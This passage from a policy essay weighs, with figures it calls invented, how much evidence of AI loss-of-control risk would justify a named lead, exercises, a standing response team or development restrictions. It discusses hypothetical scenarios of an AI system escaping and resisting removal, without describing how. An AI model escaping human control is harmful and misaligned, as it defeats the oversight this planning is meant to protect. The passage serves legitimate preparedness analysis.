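The earlier cost figures are invented, but they illustrate how much evidence each kind of preparation might need. With a possible loss of £100 billion, naming a lead and running an exercise broke even at a probability of 0.1% a year, or about 0.5% over five years. The official in the first example could therefore just about justify those steps before any incident. A standing team broke even at 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over five years. One serious incident in ordinary use could be enough to justify the team, but a typical test incident would not be, because it raised the five-year estimate to only 0.75%.

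Restrictions on development broke even at a 10% chance of loss of control a year, or about 41% over five years. To move from 0.5% to 41%, the official would need evidence about 140 times as likely in a world heading for a loss of control as in one that isn't. A single incident is unlikely to provide evidence that strong unless it is already a disaster. Advocates who would restrict AI on weaker evidence are assuming a much larger loss.

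Exercises help officials estimate how much a plan would achieve, though they provide almost no evidence about whether a system will escape. If an exercise showed that existing cyber plans would deal with most of the problem, a special team might prevent so little extra damage that ministers could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

A failed exercise is harder to interpret. If the players failed because nobody knew who could call the cloud company, a cheap plan would help a great deal. If they failed because no technique could remove the system, the money should go to prevention instead of a bigger response team. The exercise's designers can produce either result by choosing how capable the system is, so an independent group should set the scenario and publish its assumptions where it safely can.

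Three years in which millions of people used AI agents without a serious incident would be good evidence about the safety of those agents, but weaker evidence about a much more capable model released in the fourth year. A sceptic would have a much stronger case for cutting the budget if precautions that worked on one generation of models kept working on the next two or three.

Officials should probably be slower to close a response team than to open one, because a minister can dissolve it in a week but rebuilding it might take two years. This caution could become an excuse for never closing a team, so the team should have a review date from the start. If by then reporting has been good, incidents have stayed minor and exercises have gone well, ministers could return the staff to cyber defence or flood planning and keep only the named lead.
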